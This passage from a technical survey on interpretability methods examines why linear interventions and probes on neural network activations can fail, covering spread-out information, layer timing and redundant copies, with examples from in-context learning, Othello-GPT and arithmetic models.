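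They first trained linear probes to identify the task from a single activation. The probes assigned each activation to the task whose average activation was nearest. From layer 4 onwards, they were 100% accurate at the last demonstration token and at the separator after it. At the first token of the new input, they reached 83%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Next they tried to transfer a task from one prompt to another. They averaged the activation at one position over ten prompts for a source task, then inserted this average at the same position in a prompt for another task. The model never carried out the source task when they did this at the last demonstration token or the first token of the new input, at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the separator's activation at layer 14 also failed. Setting the last demonstration token's activation at layer 14 to zero, or to random numbers, left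 the model's accuracy at 100%.

Replacing the activations at many positions together changed the result. In the main example, the prompt's demonstrations repeated words ("cat cat"), and the inserted activations came from the task of writing words in capitals ("CAT").

| Positions replaced at layer 8 | Answers that followed the source task |
|---|---|
| All tokens of the last demonstration | 0% |
| Inputs of all five demonstrations | 0% |
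| Outputs of all five demonstrations | 94% |
| All demonstration tokens | 96% |

The last two figures come from 50 test inputs each, and their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so the outputs seem to account for nearly all of the effect.

Cheng and Zhang also replaced random subsets of the roughly 19 output tokens and averaged the results over three pairs of tasks. Replacing up to seven tokens transferred the source task at most 1% of the time, while replacing ten transferred it 10% of the time and replacing all of them 90%. They conclude that there is little redundancy and that each output position contributes necessary information. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their ablations, in which destroying the activation at the last demonstration token did no harm. Copies at many positions would explain both results, because the remaining copies would preserve the original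 task when one is destroyed or replaced. At layer 8, the first token of the new input gave 38% of its attention to the demonstration outputs, or about 2% to each token.

In a simple vote with equal weights, ten of the 19 tokens should have been just enough, but the actual threshold was higher. This may be because some positions matter more than others, or because the model deals poorly with a mixture of activations from two tasks.

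### How far the in-context learning result goes

The 94% and 96% figures are for one pair of tasks. Across all 56 ordered pairs, the mean was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50% or more. Cheng and Zhang repeated the main example in three other models, with ten test inputs each, and found 90% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 60% for Llama-3.2-1B and 40% for Gemma-2-2B.

The interventions on the many failed pairs replaced complete activations at all the relevant positions, so neither a badly chosen subspace nor an unedited demonstration can explain the failures. Cheng and Zhang attribute them to the format of the answers. Transfer was 0% from writing a word in capitals to writing it in capitals with a full stop, although the operation is the same. Transfer was 95% to 100% between two versions of a sentiment task, one answering "positive" or "negative" and the other "good" or "bad". They propose that the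 demonstrations supply a template for the output, and that a transplant works only when the two templates are compatible. If this is right, a researcher who looked for a variable representing the abstract task would have the wrong variable as well as too few positions.

Replacing all demonstration tokens with average activations transferred the task only 5% of the time at layer 0 and 15% at layer 4, before the peak of 96% at layer 8. Cheng and Zhang suggest that the templates are incomplete in the early layers. But much of the early failure may come from the averaging, because an average over ten different prompts is not the representation of any actual text. Copying every demonstration token from a single source prompt near the input would amount to giving the model that prompt's demonstrations, and it should then carry out the source task.

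Averaging can also destroy a nonlinear code. In the small "and" network, the two states with equal inputs lie at opposite corners of a square, so their average is the centre. The two states with unequal inputs have the same average, so replacing activations with averages would erase the difference between equal and unequal inputs. This is unlikely to explain the single-position failures at layer 8, because the successful intervention used the same kind of averages.

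Cheng and Zhang write that replacing any single activation gives no transfer, but they tested only three positions and did not separately test the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. By layer 16, replacing all the demonstration tokens transferred the task only 10% of the time, and adding noise to the first token of the new input had almost no effect. The information had probably moved to other positions by then, and the last token is an obvious one to test.

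### When one position is enough

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) made models perform tasks by changing their activity at the last token alone. They searched for small sets of neurons in the outputs of attention heads and added a fixed amount to each. They tested three models on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, using prompts without demonstrations. Without an intervention, average accuracy on the two groups of tasks was between 1% and 28%, depending on the model. Changing 64 neurons raised it to between 86% and 98%.

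One position may have been enough here because the prompt had no demonstrations and nothing else in it specified a different task, whereas Cheng and Zhang's prompts contained five examples of the original task. The two studies also differ in that Ernst and colleagues optimised their edits and made them at a different token. A cleaner test would apply the same edit to prompts with and without demonstrations of a competing task. If the edit worked only without them, the unedited demonstrations would be the likely cause of the failure.

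Cheng and Zhang also suggest that earlier methods succeeded with a single vector because averaging over prompts captures the distributed information. But they averaged over prompts in their single-position experiments too, and those still failed.

### Editing a range of layers in Othello-GPT

Information removed from one position can also return in later layers. When Li and colleagues edited the board state in Othello-GPT, they changed the activation only at the most recent move, but they did so at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. They expected that if they edited just one layer, attention in later layers would bring back information about the original board from the positions of earlier moves.

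In one game, the researchers flipped the disc on square C4 at the first edited layer, but at the next layer the probe showed its original colour again. They repeated the edit there and at the following layers, and the network eventually stopped restoring the old colour.

The edits worked best when they started at layer 4 and covered five layers. Starting earlier altered activations that did not yet represent the board reliably. Starting much later still changed the probe's output, but left too few layers for the network to compute the legal moves on the new board.

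Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, later described this problem in terms of cuts through the computation. The activations of all tokens at one layer form a complete cut, because all information from the input must pass through them to reach the output. The last token's activation is only part of that cut, so information from before the edit can still reach the output through other tokens. In Othello-GPT, editing the last token at a single layer had some effect, but less than editing it at several layers. Li and colleagues suggest that a method for editing all tokens at one layer might work as well, though nobody had developed one for this network.

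Linear edits also need to be made at several layers. Nanda and colleagues varied which layers they added their linear directions to, and found that the predictions changed properly only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that the network may use information that earlier layers left in the residual stream, or that later layers may repair the computation after the edit. Both explanations are compatible with the restored disc on C4.

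Editing a single layer sometimes works. In his first case studies, Nanda reversed a square's value along the probe's direction after layer 4 only, and the network usually changed its moves accordingly. In the first case where this did not work well, editing after layer 3 did. The edits were imperfect, and newly legal moves tended to get lower scores than moves that were already legal.

The result also depended on the size of the edit, which Nanda multiplied by factors of up to 16. In the voting example, one position could outweigh the other nine if the researcher replaced its +1 with a value below −9. An interchange intervention can't do this, because it inserts only values that occur on real inputs. So a scaled-up edit may work at a site where an interchange intervention fails, but it also pushes the network further from its normal states.

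Hazineh and colleagues tested single-layer edits more systematically in their own eight-layer Othello network. They changed the activation to represent the board after a different move, then compared the network's predictions with those for a game in which that move had actually been played. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, even though linear probes there were about 99.5% accurate. Probably the network has already used its representation of the board to predict the next move by then, and the representation merely remains in the residual stream.

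They also suggest that the network may rely on simpler statistics late in the game, when their edits had less effect. This is less convincing given that Nanda and colleagues, who edited several layers, reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112 in positions after move 30. The networks and measures of success differed, but the comparison shows that a weak effect from editing one layer is poor evidence that a network has stopped using a variable.

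### Why separate tests of each layer can miss a joint effect

Testing every layer separately is not the same as testing them together. Ernst and colleagues changed pairs of neurons in different layers of Llama 3.2 and found that the best strength for one change could depend on the strength of the other. When they edited fewer than 64 neurons, spreading the edits over many layers gave substantially higher accuracy than confining them to one. With 64 or more, editing a single layer about a third of the way through the model was enough. A failure at one layer may therefore be due to editing too few neurons as much as to the choice of layer.

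In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways to test which MLP layers matter for recalling facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They either restored the outputs of several neighbouring layers at once, or restored one layer at a time and added up the effects. Restoring the layers together picked out the important ones more sharply.

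### Whole-state patching as a control

Whole-state patching is the main way to tell whether an intervention failed because of where it was applied or because of how the variable is encoded. It replaces the entire activation with the source's, so it carries over the source's value however the variable is encoded. If the output still does not change, a nonlinear encoding at that site cannot be the reason. Either other sites supplied the old value, or the network does not use the variable at that site.

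The patch replaces every variable at the site, so the inputs need to be chosen carefully. In the "and" network, replacing the state for (1, 0) with the state for (0, 1) changes both inputs. It is best to use pairs that differ only in the variable under test, so that patching the whole site should have the same effect as changing that variable alone. Without such pairs, the researcher has to work out what the high-level causal model predicts when all the variables at the site change together.

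IIA can also miss partial effects because it counts only whether the final answer changed, so a site that contributes a tenth of the effect scores zero. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the network's raw scores for the two competing answers, which we scale so that 0 is the base run and 1 is the source run. In the voting example, swapping one of the ten positions moves the total from 1 to 0.8, which is 0.1 of the full distance to −1. A researcher who found 0.1 at each of ten positions would have good reason to suspect copies, even though IIA would be zero at every position.

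If whole-state patching succeeds where the linear swap failed, the failure can be explained without assuming that the information was spread out. The encoding may be nonlinear, but the variable may also have been wrong or the search poor. The patch may also have carried over the answer itself. At the last token in the last layer of Othello-GPT, replacing the whole activation replaces the predicted moves, because nothing else feeds into them. In Hazineh and colleagues' network, a linear edit of the board has no effect there. Together, these facts show only that the network has already computed its moves, though they could be mistaken for evidence that it encodes the board nonlinearly.

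Information spread over several positions is much less of a concern in some architectures. A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time, and its state at each step contains all the information from earlier symbols that later steps can use. Untouched token positions therefore cannot explain why linear swaps failed in the recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues.

### When the control misleads

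A whole-state patch can leave the output unchanged even though the site matters, if it brings in two changes with opposite effects. Suppose the site stores x and y, and the output depends on x − y. Both are 1 on the base input and 3 on the source input. Replacing the whole activation leaves the difference at 0, but replacing x alone would change it to 2. If a linear swap of x failed because the network encoded x nonlinearly, the whole-state patch would wrongly seem to rule out that explanation.

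In one task, some attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, raise the score of the correct answer while others lower it, and Zhang and Nanda detected both kinds. Such opposing effects may be one reason why trained subspaces often had more effect than whole-state patches in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Using pairs that differ only in the tested variable reduces the problem, but doesn't remove it if that variable itself has opposing effects. Patching each component that writes to the site separately can reveal these effects.

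A partial swap can also create a state that no real input produces. If a researcher replaces three tokens of a ten-token prompt, the later layers receive three activations that fit one text and seven that fit another. The network may then give an answer that fits neither text. This could have happened when Dalton replaced eight tokens in a model doing addition and never got the predicted answer. To check for this, a researcher can patch from a different input with the same value of the variable. If the output changes, the replacement itself is disruptive.

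Random noise carries a greater risk of damaging the model's later computation in general. Cheng and Zhang found that adding strong noise to the first token of the new input disrupted 53% to 100% of correct answers at the layers they tested up to layer 14. When they instead replaced that activation at layer 14 with an average from another task, the model still got 93% right. The noise may have caused general damage, so its effect is weak evidence that this position holds the task. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, an attention head that helps GPT-2 small appeared to harm it when they used noise, but not when they used activations from other prompts.

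### Widening the intervention step by step

A researcher whose linear swap has failed can use whole-state patches to find out how far the information is spread:

1. Replace the whole activation at the original site, and measure the raw scores as well as the final answer.
2. If that has little effect, replace all positions in one region of the prompt at the same layer, such as all the tokens of a number or all the demonstration outputs. Repeat this at other layers.
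3. If no single layer is enough, replace one position, or one region, over a range of layers.
4. Once a patch works, remove positions and layers from it until it stops working.
5. Run the linear search again on the smallest set of sites that worked.

The last step is essential because the earlier ones don't test the form of the encoding. The linear search can use a separate subspace at each site, but it has to change all of them in the same run.

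| Whole-state patching | Linear swap at the sites where patching worked | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Works at the original site | Fails | Spread is not needed to explain the failure |
| Works only over a wider set | Works | The variable is spread out and linearly encoded |
| Works only over a wider set | Fails | Spread explains the first failure, but the form of the encoding is still open |
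| Fails over every set tried | Not applicable | The hypothesis or the choice of sites is wrong, or the patches disrupt the network |

Intervening on a range of layers can work less well than intervening on one. In Cheng and Zhang's experiments, replacing the demonstration activations at layer 8 alone gave 90% transfer, but holding them fixed at their replaced values through all later layers reduced it to 65%. Replacing all the demonstrations had already removed most of the competing information, and keeping the values fixed prevented the model from processing them normally. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, repeated edits helped because the earlier moves continued to supply information about the old board.

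### Patches that replace the input

A wide enough whole-state patch will succeed whether or not the hypothesis is true. If a researcher replaces the activations of all tokens at one layer, the rest of the network runs as it would on the source input and gives the source's output. The network also gives the source's output if the patch covers a range of layers that includes the last token at the final layer. This result can help check that the code works, but it isn't evidence about the variable.

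Patches just short of this limit are hard to interpret. Replacing all the demonstrations early in the network is close to rewriting the prompt, so a change in the model's answers shows little more than that the model uses its demonstrations. Cheng and Zhang's result is more specific, because replacing the outputs was enough and replacing the inputs was not. Averaging over ten prompts helps because it blurs the particular words and leaves mainly what the prompts have in common, though that still includes the format and length of the answers as well as the task.

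A successful patch over many sites also doesn't show how each site contributes. The sites could hold copies of one variable, parts of it, or several variables that the network combines later. Measuring how patching each site alone changes the raw scores helps to distinguish these cases, as does ablating progressively larger sets of positions. If the positions hold copies, performance should survive the ablation of several of them, but if they hold parts, ablating even one should reduce it.

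Cheng and Zhang replaced all 3,072 numbers at every position they patched, and left the question of whether particular directions would be enough to future work. Their experiments therefore explain why a single-position intervention can fail even if nothing is encoded nonlinearly, but they don't establish that the task is linearly encoded across the demonstrations. Testing that would require swapping a low-dimensional subspace at all of the roughly 19 output tokens at once.

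## Had the variable been computed yet?

A researcher can intervene at every relevant position and still choose a layer where the network hasn't computed the variable yet. For example, the early layers of a network that adds numbers may hold only the numbers themselves. A flexible probe trained on such a layer can compute the sum itself and predict it accurately, but a linear swap of the sum fails because no direction represents it yet. Nonlinear encoding would produce the same two results.

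### How ingredients can pass for a nonlinear code

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers. The researcher's high-level causal model has two variables for the ones column: the last digit of the answer and the carry into the tens. But at the tested layer, the network represents only the two ones digits, as numbers a and b along perpendicular axes. Later layers compute the last digit and the carry from a + b.

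With 23 + 14 = 37 as the base and 28 + 16 = 44 as the source, swapping the carry should keep the last digit and raise the tens digit, which gives 47. Swapping the last digit should give 34. The later layers would produce 47 only if a + b were 17, and 34 only if it were 4. Every linear swap therefore fails for both variables, because a + b is 7 in the base and 14 in the source, and a swap along any single direction puts it between about 6.7 and 14.3. Swapping both axes makes it 14, which produces the source's answer, 44.

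Even a perfect linear probe doesn't guarantee that the network has computed a variable, because the probe may be computing it from a and b. A small nonlinear probe can compute the last digit this way without error. A linear probe can't, because totals of 4 and 14 both end in 4, but the totals between them don't. It can compute the carry, though, since it only has to check whether a + b exceeds 9.5. This could partly explain why Dalton's linear probes found the carries but swapping them rarely worked.

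The swaps fail here because a and b determine two things, and the hypothesis requires one to change while the other stays the same. The product of relative colour and player in Othello had the same structure. If the values used to compute the tested variable affect the output only through that variable, a linear swap can succeed before the network has computed it. For example, in a network that adds three numbers, replacing the first two together has the same effect as replacing their sum, whether or not the network has added them yet.

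### What an accurate probe shows at an early layer

Information theory sets no limit on how early a probe can succeed. By the data-processing inequality, processing a signal can't add information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) discusses the odd consequence that, under mild conditions, a language model's activations hold the same information about any task as the original sentence. With unlimited data, an ideal probe could read the last digit of a sum from the input text. Layers differ in how easily a probe can extract this information. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) concludes that if a probe can approximate any function, its success may come from its own expressive power.

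Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call this mistake the "readout fallacy". They trained small networks to estimate a quantity from two noisy signals. Earlier work had concluded that such networks represent a full probability distribution over the quantity. Nonlinear probes could decode this distribution from the hidden layer, but other probes could mostly reconstruct the raw inputs as well as they could from a "copycat" network, whose hidden layer just copies its inputs. In a second task, estimating the sum of two quantities, a nonlinear probe outperformed a linear one, but the gap was not significantly different from the gap in untrained networks, so it was poor evidence that the networks had learned a nonlinear code.

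A residual stream can carry both the inputs and the variable computed from them, so finding the inputs does not prove that the variable is missing. If a probe can read the total at some site but no probe can distinguish 3 + 4 from 2 + 5 there, the network has probably done the addition, and a failed linear swap is better evidence about how the total is encoded.

A control task with random labels tests for a different problem, which is that a probe may be able to learn arbitrary labels. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe for the colour of objects placed the right answer among its top ten 82% to 88% of the time in six models. It did so 88% to 99% of the time on the control task, so its success with colour is not evidence that the models represent colour. However, a probe can pass this test by computing a variable from other information in the activations, since the computation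 helps only with the true labels.

It is better to compare the layer's probe with one that receives the variable's ingredients directly. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that measures what a layer adds to a baseline such as the identity of each word. With this correction, properties such as part of speech turned out to be accessible at deeper layers than researchers had thought.

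### Not yet computed, or encoded nonlinearly?

Together, a and b determine the last digit, although no flat subspace isolates it. Measurements at that site alone therefore can't refute the claim that a and b encode the digit nonlinearly. But this sense of "encode" is so broad that the text of an addition problem also encodes its answer.

If the site encodes the last digit in a form that the network uses, some later component should respond to the digit and treat 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 alike. If the network has not computed the digit yet, later components should take in a and b and combine them. The final answer doesn't distinguish these cases, because a network that adds correctly gives the same answer to both problems either way. To tell them apart, the researcher has to change only what particular components read from the site. When a single MLP takes in a and b and outputs the digit, there may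 be no further fact about whether it "decodes" or "computes" the digit, although "not yet computed" is a more informative description of what the earlier layers did.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) reports a test of this kind. Darade and Thorat trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B, where D specifies the digit's position. The answer is ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B. Three networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases held out from training.

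At the token for D, linear probes recovered the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96, while a linear regression on N, B and D reached only 0.50. This gap does not establish that the network had learned to do the division, because untrained networks with the same architecture also made the intermediate quantities substantially decodable, in some cases nearly as well as trained ones. A random network already mixes its inputs nonlinearly, which can make these quantities linearly decodable. Comparing a layer only with a linear probe on the raw inputs would not have revealed this.

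Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from the D token, at every layer, with the corresponding values from another prompt.

| What differed in the other prompt | Original answer | Other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions used D from this token but not the quotient. Only the output positions come after this token, so swapping the quotient here would almost certainly have failed, however the token encoded it. A search for the network's main attention routes found that N, B and D mostly travel separately to the output positions and combine there. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the three combine, so the network may still compute the quotient there.

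A similar gap appears in a language model that writes out its reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an exploratory experiment in which swapping the whole activation at layer 20 strongly affected which candidate answer the model mentioned next. However, the final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The model may not have computed its final answer by that point, or other tokens may have carried it.

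### Adding three numbers, layer by layer

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, until it could perfectly add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10. At each layer, they used DAS to test seven high-level models. Three had a variable for a single number, three had a variable for the sum of two numbers, and one had a variable for the full sum. Each swap covered all six token positions at once, so an unedited position could not explain a failure.

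The models with separate numbers fitted well up to layer 4. At layer 11, only the full sum fitted. Between those layers, the separate numbers and the partial sums both fitted imperfectly. X + Y was the most accurate of the partial sums, which makes sense because the token for Y can receive information about X, which comes before it, but not about Z, which comes after it.

The full sum had an IIA of 100% at every layer, including early layers where the network had not yet added anything. A subspace that carries all three numbers also carries their sum, so swapping it produces the source's answer. The researchers call this model trivial for that reason. In a layer sweep like this, the clearest sign that the network has combined two numbers is that a researcher can no longer swap one of them alone.

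Pîslar and colleagues propose that layer 7 represents different quantities for different inputs. For some sums, the network has already combined two numbers by that layer, while for others it still represents them separately. A researcher who had tested only X + Y there would have found a mediocre IIA and might have suspected a partly nonlinear code.

For example, suppose the network has added X and Y by layer 7 for 70% of inputs, and a swap works only if the base and source are at the same stage. Swapping X alone can work only when the network has not yet added X and Y for either input, which is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of pairs. Swapping X + Y can work for those pairs and for the 49% in which it has added them for both inputs, or 58% in total. Both hypotheses would score well below 100%, even though every stage is linear.

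To find these groups of inputs, their method first trains a subspace for each simple high-level model and tests swaps between pairs of inputs. For each model, it then builds the largest set of inputs it can find within which swaps succeed at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It assigns the largest of these sets to the corresponding model and repeats the process with the remaining inputs. Any left over go to the trivial model. The combined model uses different intermediate variables for different inputs, and its strength is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model.

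At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required success rate was 90% or higher, but not when it was 80%. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, one combination covered 75% of inputs with no failed swaps, and each of its component models covered at most half.

These results fit the idea that different inputs are at different stages of the computation, but they don't establish it. The method groups inputs by whether their swaps worked, so adding more candidate models will tend to raise coverage whatever the cause of the failures. Two copies of a number, or a poorly trained subspace, could also make swaps work for some inputs and fail for others. The evidence would be stronger if some property of the inputs, such as the size of X, predicted which model would fit new pairs.

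### Mental arithmetic at the last token

A larger language model may begin the useful computation much later than one would expect. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied how Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, solves problems such as 42 + 20 − 15 in a single step. They removed as much of the computation as possible while keeping the answers correct, in three stages:

1. They replaced each token's activation after the first 15 layers with its average over problems that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The token "42" kept its own value and its general context, but lost any information about the other numbers in the problem.
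2. In the next two layers, they let only the last token attend to the others.
3. In the remaining layers, each token could attend only to itself and to a marker at the start of the text.

They then measured how often the reduced model was right on problems that the full model had answered correctly.

| Problem | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the reduced model on problems the full model got right |
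|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% |

For A + B + C, the model didn't need to exchange information between the numbers in the first 15 layers, but accuracy collapsed when the first stage was extended to 16 layers. Within the two transfer layers, a few attention heads accounted for most of the transfer, and three of them attended to the first, second and third numbers respectively. The model thus seems to move the numbers to the last token separately and combine them there.

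The better place to look for A + B is therefore the last token, after the transfer but before about layer 24, where the correct answer becomes readable if one converts the activation directly into word scores. A researcher might instead try a swap at the token for B, at an early or middle layer where the model could have stored the first partial result, but would find nothing because that token never receives the value of A in the reduced model. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B also did its month arithmetic at the last token.

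The reduced model shows that Llama can add three numbers without earlier exchanges, though the full model may still make some. To check the full model, Mamidanna and colleagues cut the last token's attention to the other tokens in one layer at a time. Cutting it in layer 15 caused a large drop on every type of problem. The lower figures for A + B and A × B suggest that earlier exchanges contribute something to those tasks. The timing also depends on the wording. The same reduced model almost always failed when the sum appeared in a story about cookies (0.5%) or in a line of Python code (0.1%), so a layer that suits one prompt format may be wrong for another.

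### Intervening too late

The opposite mistake is to change a variable after the network has finished using it. This probably happened in the last two layers of Hazineh and colleagues' Othello network. Intervening too late may also explain why the linear search in Geiger and colleagues' object-matching network found the equality of each pair in the first layer but not in the third. By the third layer, the network had presumably combined the two equalities into its answer.

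Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, found both limits in month arithmetic. They tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about adding months to a date. To change the starting month from January to February, they added the difference between the average activations for the two months to the activation at the month's token. These edits had their main effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. In the final third, edits to the answer, made the same way at the last token, had more effect. Tasks with weekdays and clock times showed the same pattern. Editing the starting month in a late layer, or the answer in an early one, would have had little effect, even though simple linear edits worked in other layers.

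Chawla and colleagues observed the whole sequence for one variable in one of their Othello networks. They had trained it on both standard Othello and the variant in which a move flips only the outermost two discs. Many openings are legal in both games, so the network has to track which game is more likely. The researchers trained linear probes to predict this likelihood, then added the direction for the variant to the activations at different layers.

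| Layers | Linear probe for the likely game | Effect of adding the variant's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | No better than a probe on the raw list of moves | Little |
| 5 | About 90% accurate | Clear shift towards the variant's moves |
| 6–8 | About 90% accurate | Little |

Without the comparison with raw moves, one might have thought that the first four layers already represented the game. The accurate probes and failed edits in layers 6 to 8 would have looked like signs of a nonlinear code if the edit at layer 5 had not been tried. The layers where edits worked also changed with the rules. In a network trained on both standard Othello and the variant that removes enclosed discs, edits worked at layers 2 and 3 and had essentially no effect at layer 5.

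An edit can have a larger effect at a layer where the geometry is less clear. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that changing a direction for the number of digits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct shifted the model's confidence by 0.621 at layer 5 but only 0.018 at layer 16, although the categories stood out more clearly in the later layers.

### Testing every layer

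To check the timing, a researcher can run the same linear search at every layer, with the same positions, number of dimensions and training pairs. If the swap fails at one layer but works at another, the variable has a linear encoding at the layer where it works, and the failure may only reflect when the network computes or uses the variable. The researcher should choose the layer on one set of pairs and report the IIA on another, because the best of 32 scores will be partly luck.

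This works only if the search stays restricted. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the object-matching experiment with flexible nonlinear alignment maps, the difference between early and late layers disappeared. The maps also reached an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights. Such a map can compute the variable itself, as a powerful probe can, so its success at a layer doesn't show that the network has computed the variable by that layer. Less powerful nonlinear methods may still help show when a variable is computed. In *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026), a nonlinear edit targeting a model's tendency to refuse requests had little effect in early layers, worked best in middle layers and became less effective in later ones.

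Two baselines help to interpret the probes at each layer. The first applies the same probe to an untrained copy of the network, which measures how much the architecture provides before any learning. Darade and Thorat's results show that this can be a great deal. The second applies the same kind of probe to the raw inputs. Neither is enough if the probe computes the variable itself from features that earlier layers have learned, for example by multiplying relative colour by the player to move. In that case, the comparison probe should receive those features as its input.

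A successful intervention also has to come before the network has fixed its output. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) notes that patching the last layer trivially reproduces the target run's word scores, so choosing the layer with the largest effect is not meaningful. Using pairs whose predicted answer differs from both the base and source answers solves much of this problem. In the addition example, swapping the carry should give 47, while the two original answers are 37 and 44. A late swap that only copies the source's answer then counts as a failure. The full-sum model in GPT-2 can never pass this test, because it always predicts the source's answer.

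| Linear swaps across the layers | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Fail early, work in the middle, fail late | The early and late failures are due to timing |
| Work only near the end, and only if the predicted answer is the source's | The swap carries over the finished answer |
| Reach a middling score over a range of layers | Inputs may be at different stages; test groups of inputs separately |
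| Fail at every layer where whole-state patching works | Timing is a less likely explanation |

A sweep can still miss a variable that the network computes and uses within one layer, because sweeps usually test the residual stream between layers. The residual stream then holds the variable's inputs before that layer and the result of using it afterward. To find such a variable, the researcher also has to search between the attention module and the MLP, and among the MLP's hidden neurons.

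## Was the information present more than once?

Removing a variable's direction may not disrupt a network's behavior, even if the network has computed the variable by the tested layer, because the same information may also lie along another direction or reach the output by another route. This redundancy exists before the intervention, unlike self-repair, in which components change their output only after the intervention.

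### When either of two causes is enough

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each of which would have been enough alone. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies a standard example to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time misses both causes.

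Two neurons might each raise the activity of a third neuron whose response levels off, so that either one alone brings it close to its maximum. Removing one has little effect, but removing both silences the third neuron. Once researchers have found the right pair, they can recognise overdetermination because the effect of removing both is larger than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

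Mueller recommends ablating sets of components, and also activating a component on inputs where it is normally inactive. Activating one copy of a variable can reveal redundancy when the network treats the variable as true if either copy is true, so swaps that work in only one direction are a reason to suspect redundancy.

Strict overdetermination may be rare. Mueller notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that support the same output usually have additive effects, so each one's contribution can be detected in the network's raw scores.

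### Two copies in one activation

Suppose a site holds two numbers, A and B, which both equal the same variable y (+1 for true, −1 for false), so that

h = (y, y)

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses this example to explain why ablations mislead. A probe can read y from A, from B or from any mixture with a positive total weight, and its accuracy is the same in each case. The network's later layers may use a different one. If the probe has settled on A, the result of intervening on A depends on what the later layers read:

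| What the later layers read | Setting A to zero | Swapping A from an input with the opposite value | Swapping both A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Variable lost | Works | Works |
| B only | No effect | Fails | Works |
| The sum A + B | Weaker signal, same answer | The copies cancel, so no clear answer | Works |
| True if either is positive | No effect | Works only when it switches A to true | Works |

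In the second row, the network depends entirely on y and encodes it linearly, yet both interventions on A fail.

If copies A and B always agree, every state lies on one diagonal line, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns (y, y) into (1.41y, 0), a single copy. Removing or swapping this diagonal direction changes both A and B. DAS can find such a direction because it trains a rotation on the network's output. It can also find A or B alone if the network reads only that one. An ordinary probe gets no feedback from the output, so nothing in its training favors the direction the network reads.

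A swap needs more dimensions when the copies use different formats. Suppose y can be 0, 1 or 2, A stores it directly, and B is 1 only when y is 2. The possible values of (A, B) are then (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), which do not lie on one line. If the network uses both A and B, no one-dimensional swap can turn every base state into the source state, but a two-dimensional swap can. Copies at the same site are therefore a good explanation when an intervention along a probe's direction fails, but a poor one when DAS fails with plenty of dimensions.

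DAS has no such advantage if B lies outside the site, for instance at another token position or in a component that adds its output to the residual stream later. Even replacing the whole activation at the site would then swap only A.

### Refitting the probe

Jiang tested whether removing a probe's direction removes the information. The networks had four layers and 128-dimensional activations, and each used one of five architectures, including transformers and recurrent networks. They learned three tasks: Parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even), tracking the order of three objects as they are rearranged, and counting how deeply brackets are nested.

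Jiang projected out the direction that a linear probe had found, then trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. Both exceptions were Parity networks with the Mamba architecture, which carries information forward in a running state, and only one differed substantially. A probe for a variable with more than two values uses several directions, and accuracy also recovered when Jiang removed all of them.

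If task performance survives this kind of ablation, the network may still need the variable, because the ablation never removed it. Jiang argues that a large drop is just as inconclusive. In the bracket task, removing the probe's direction lowered the networks' accuracy by close to a third, though a new probe could read the depth as well as before. The remaining layers, whose weights had not changed, could no longer use the depth properly. A drop like this, well above the effect of removing random directions, shows that the network reads something along the probe's direction, but not that it would fail without the variable.

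Information can survive an ablation even if the network has not stored two exact copies of it. Suppose A and B each equal y plus independent noise, and the noise in B has four times the variance of the noise in A. The best linear probe then weights A four times as heavily as B. Removing the probe's direction changes the average state for "true" (y = 1) from (1, 1) to (−0.18, 0.71), so a new probe can still read y from B. A later layer that adds A and B would get an average of 0.53 instead of 2, which still has the right sign. This happens because the best direction for reading a variable often differs from the direction in which the activations change with the variable.

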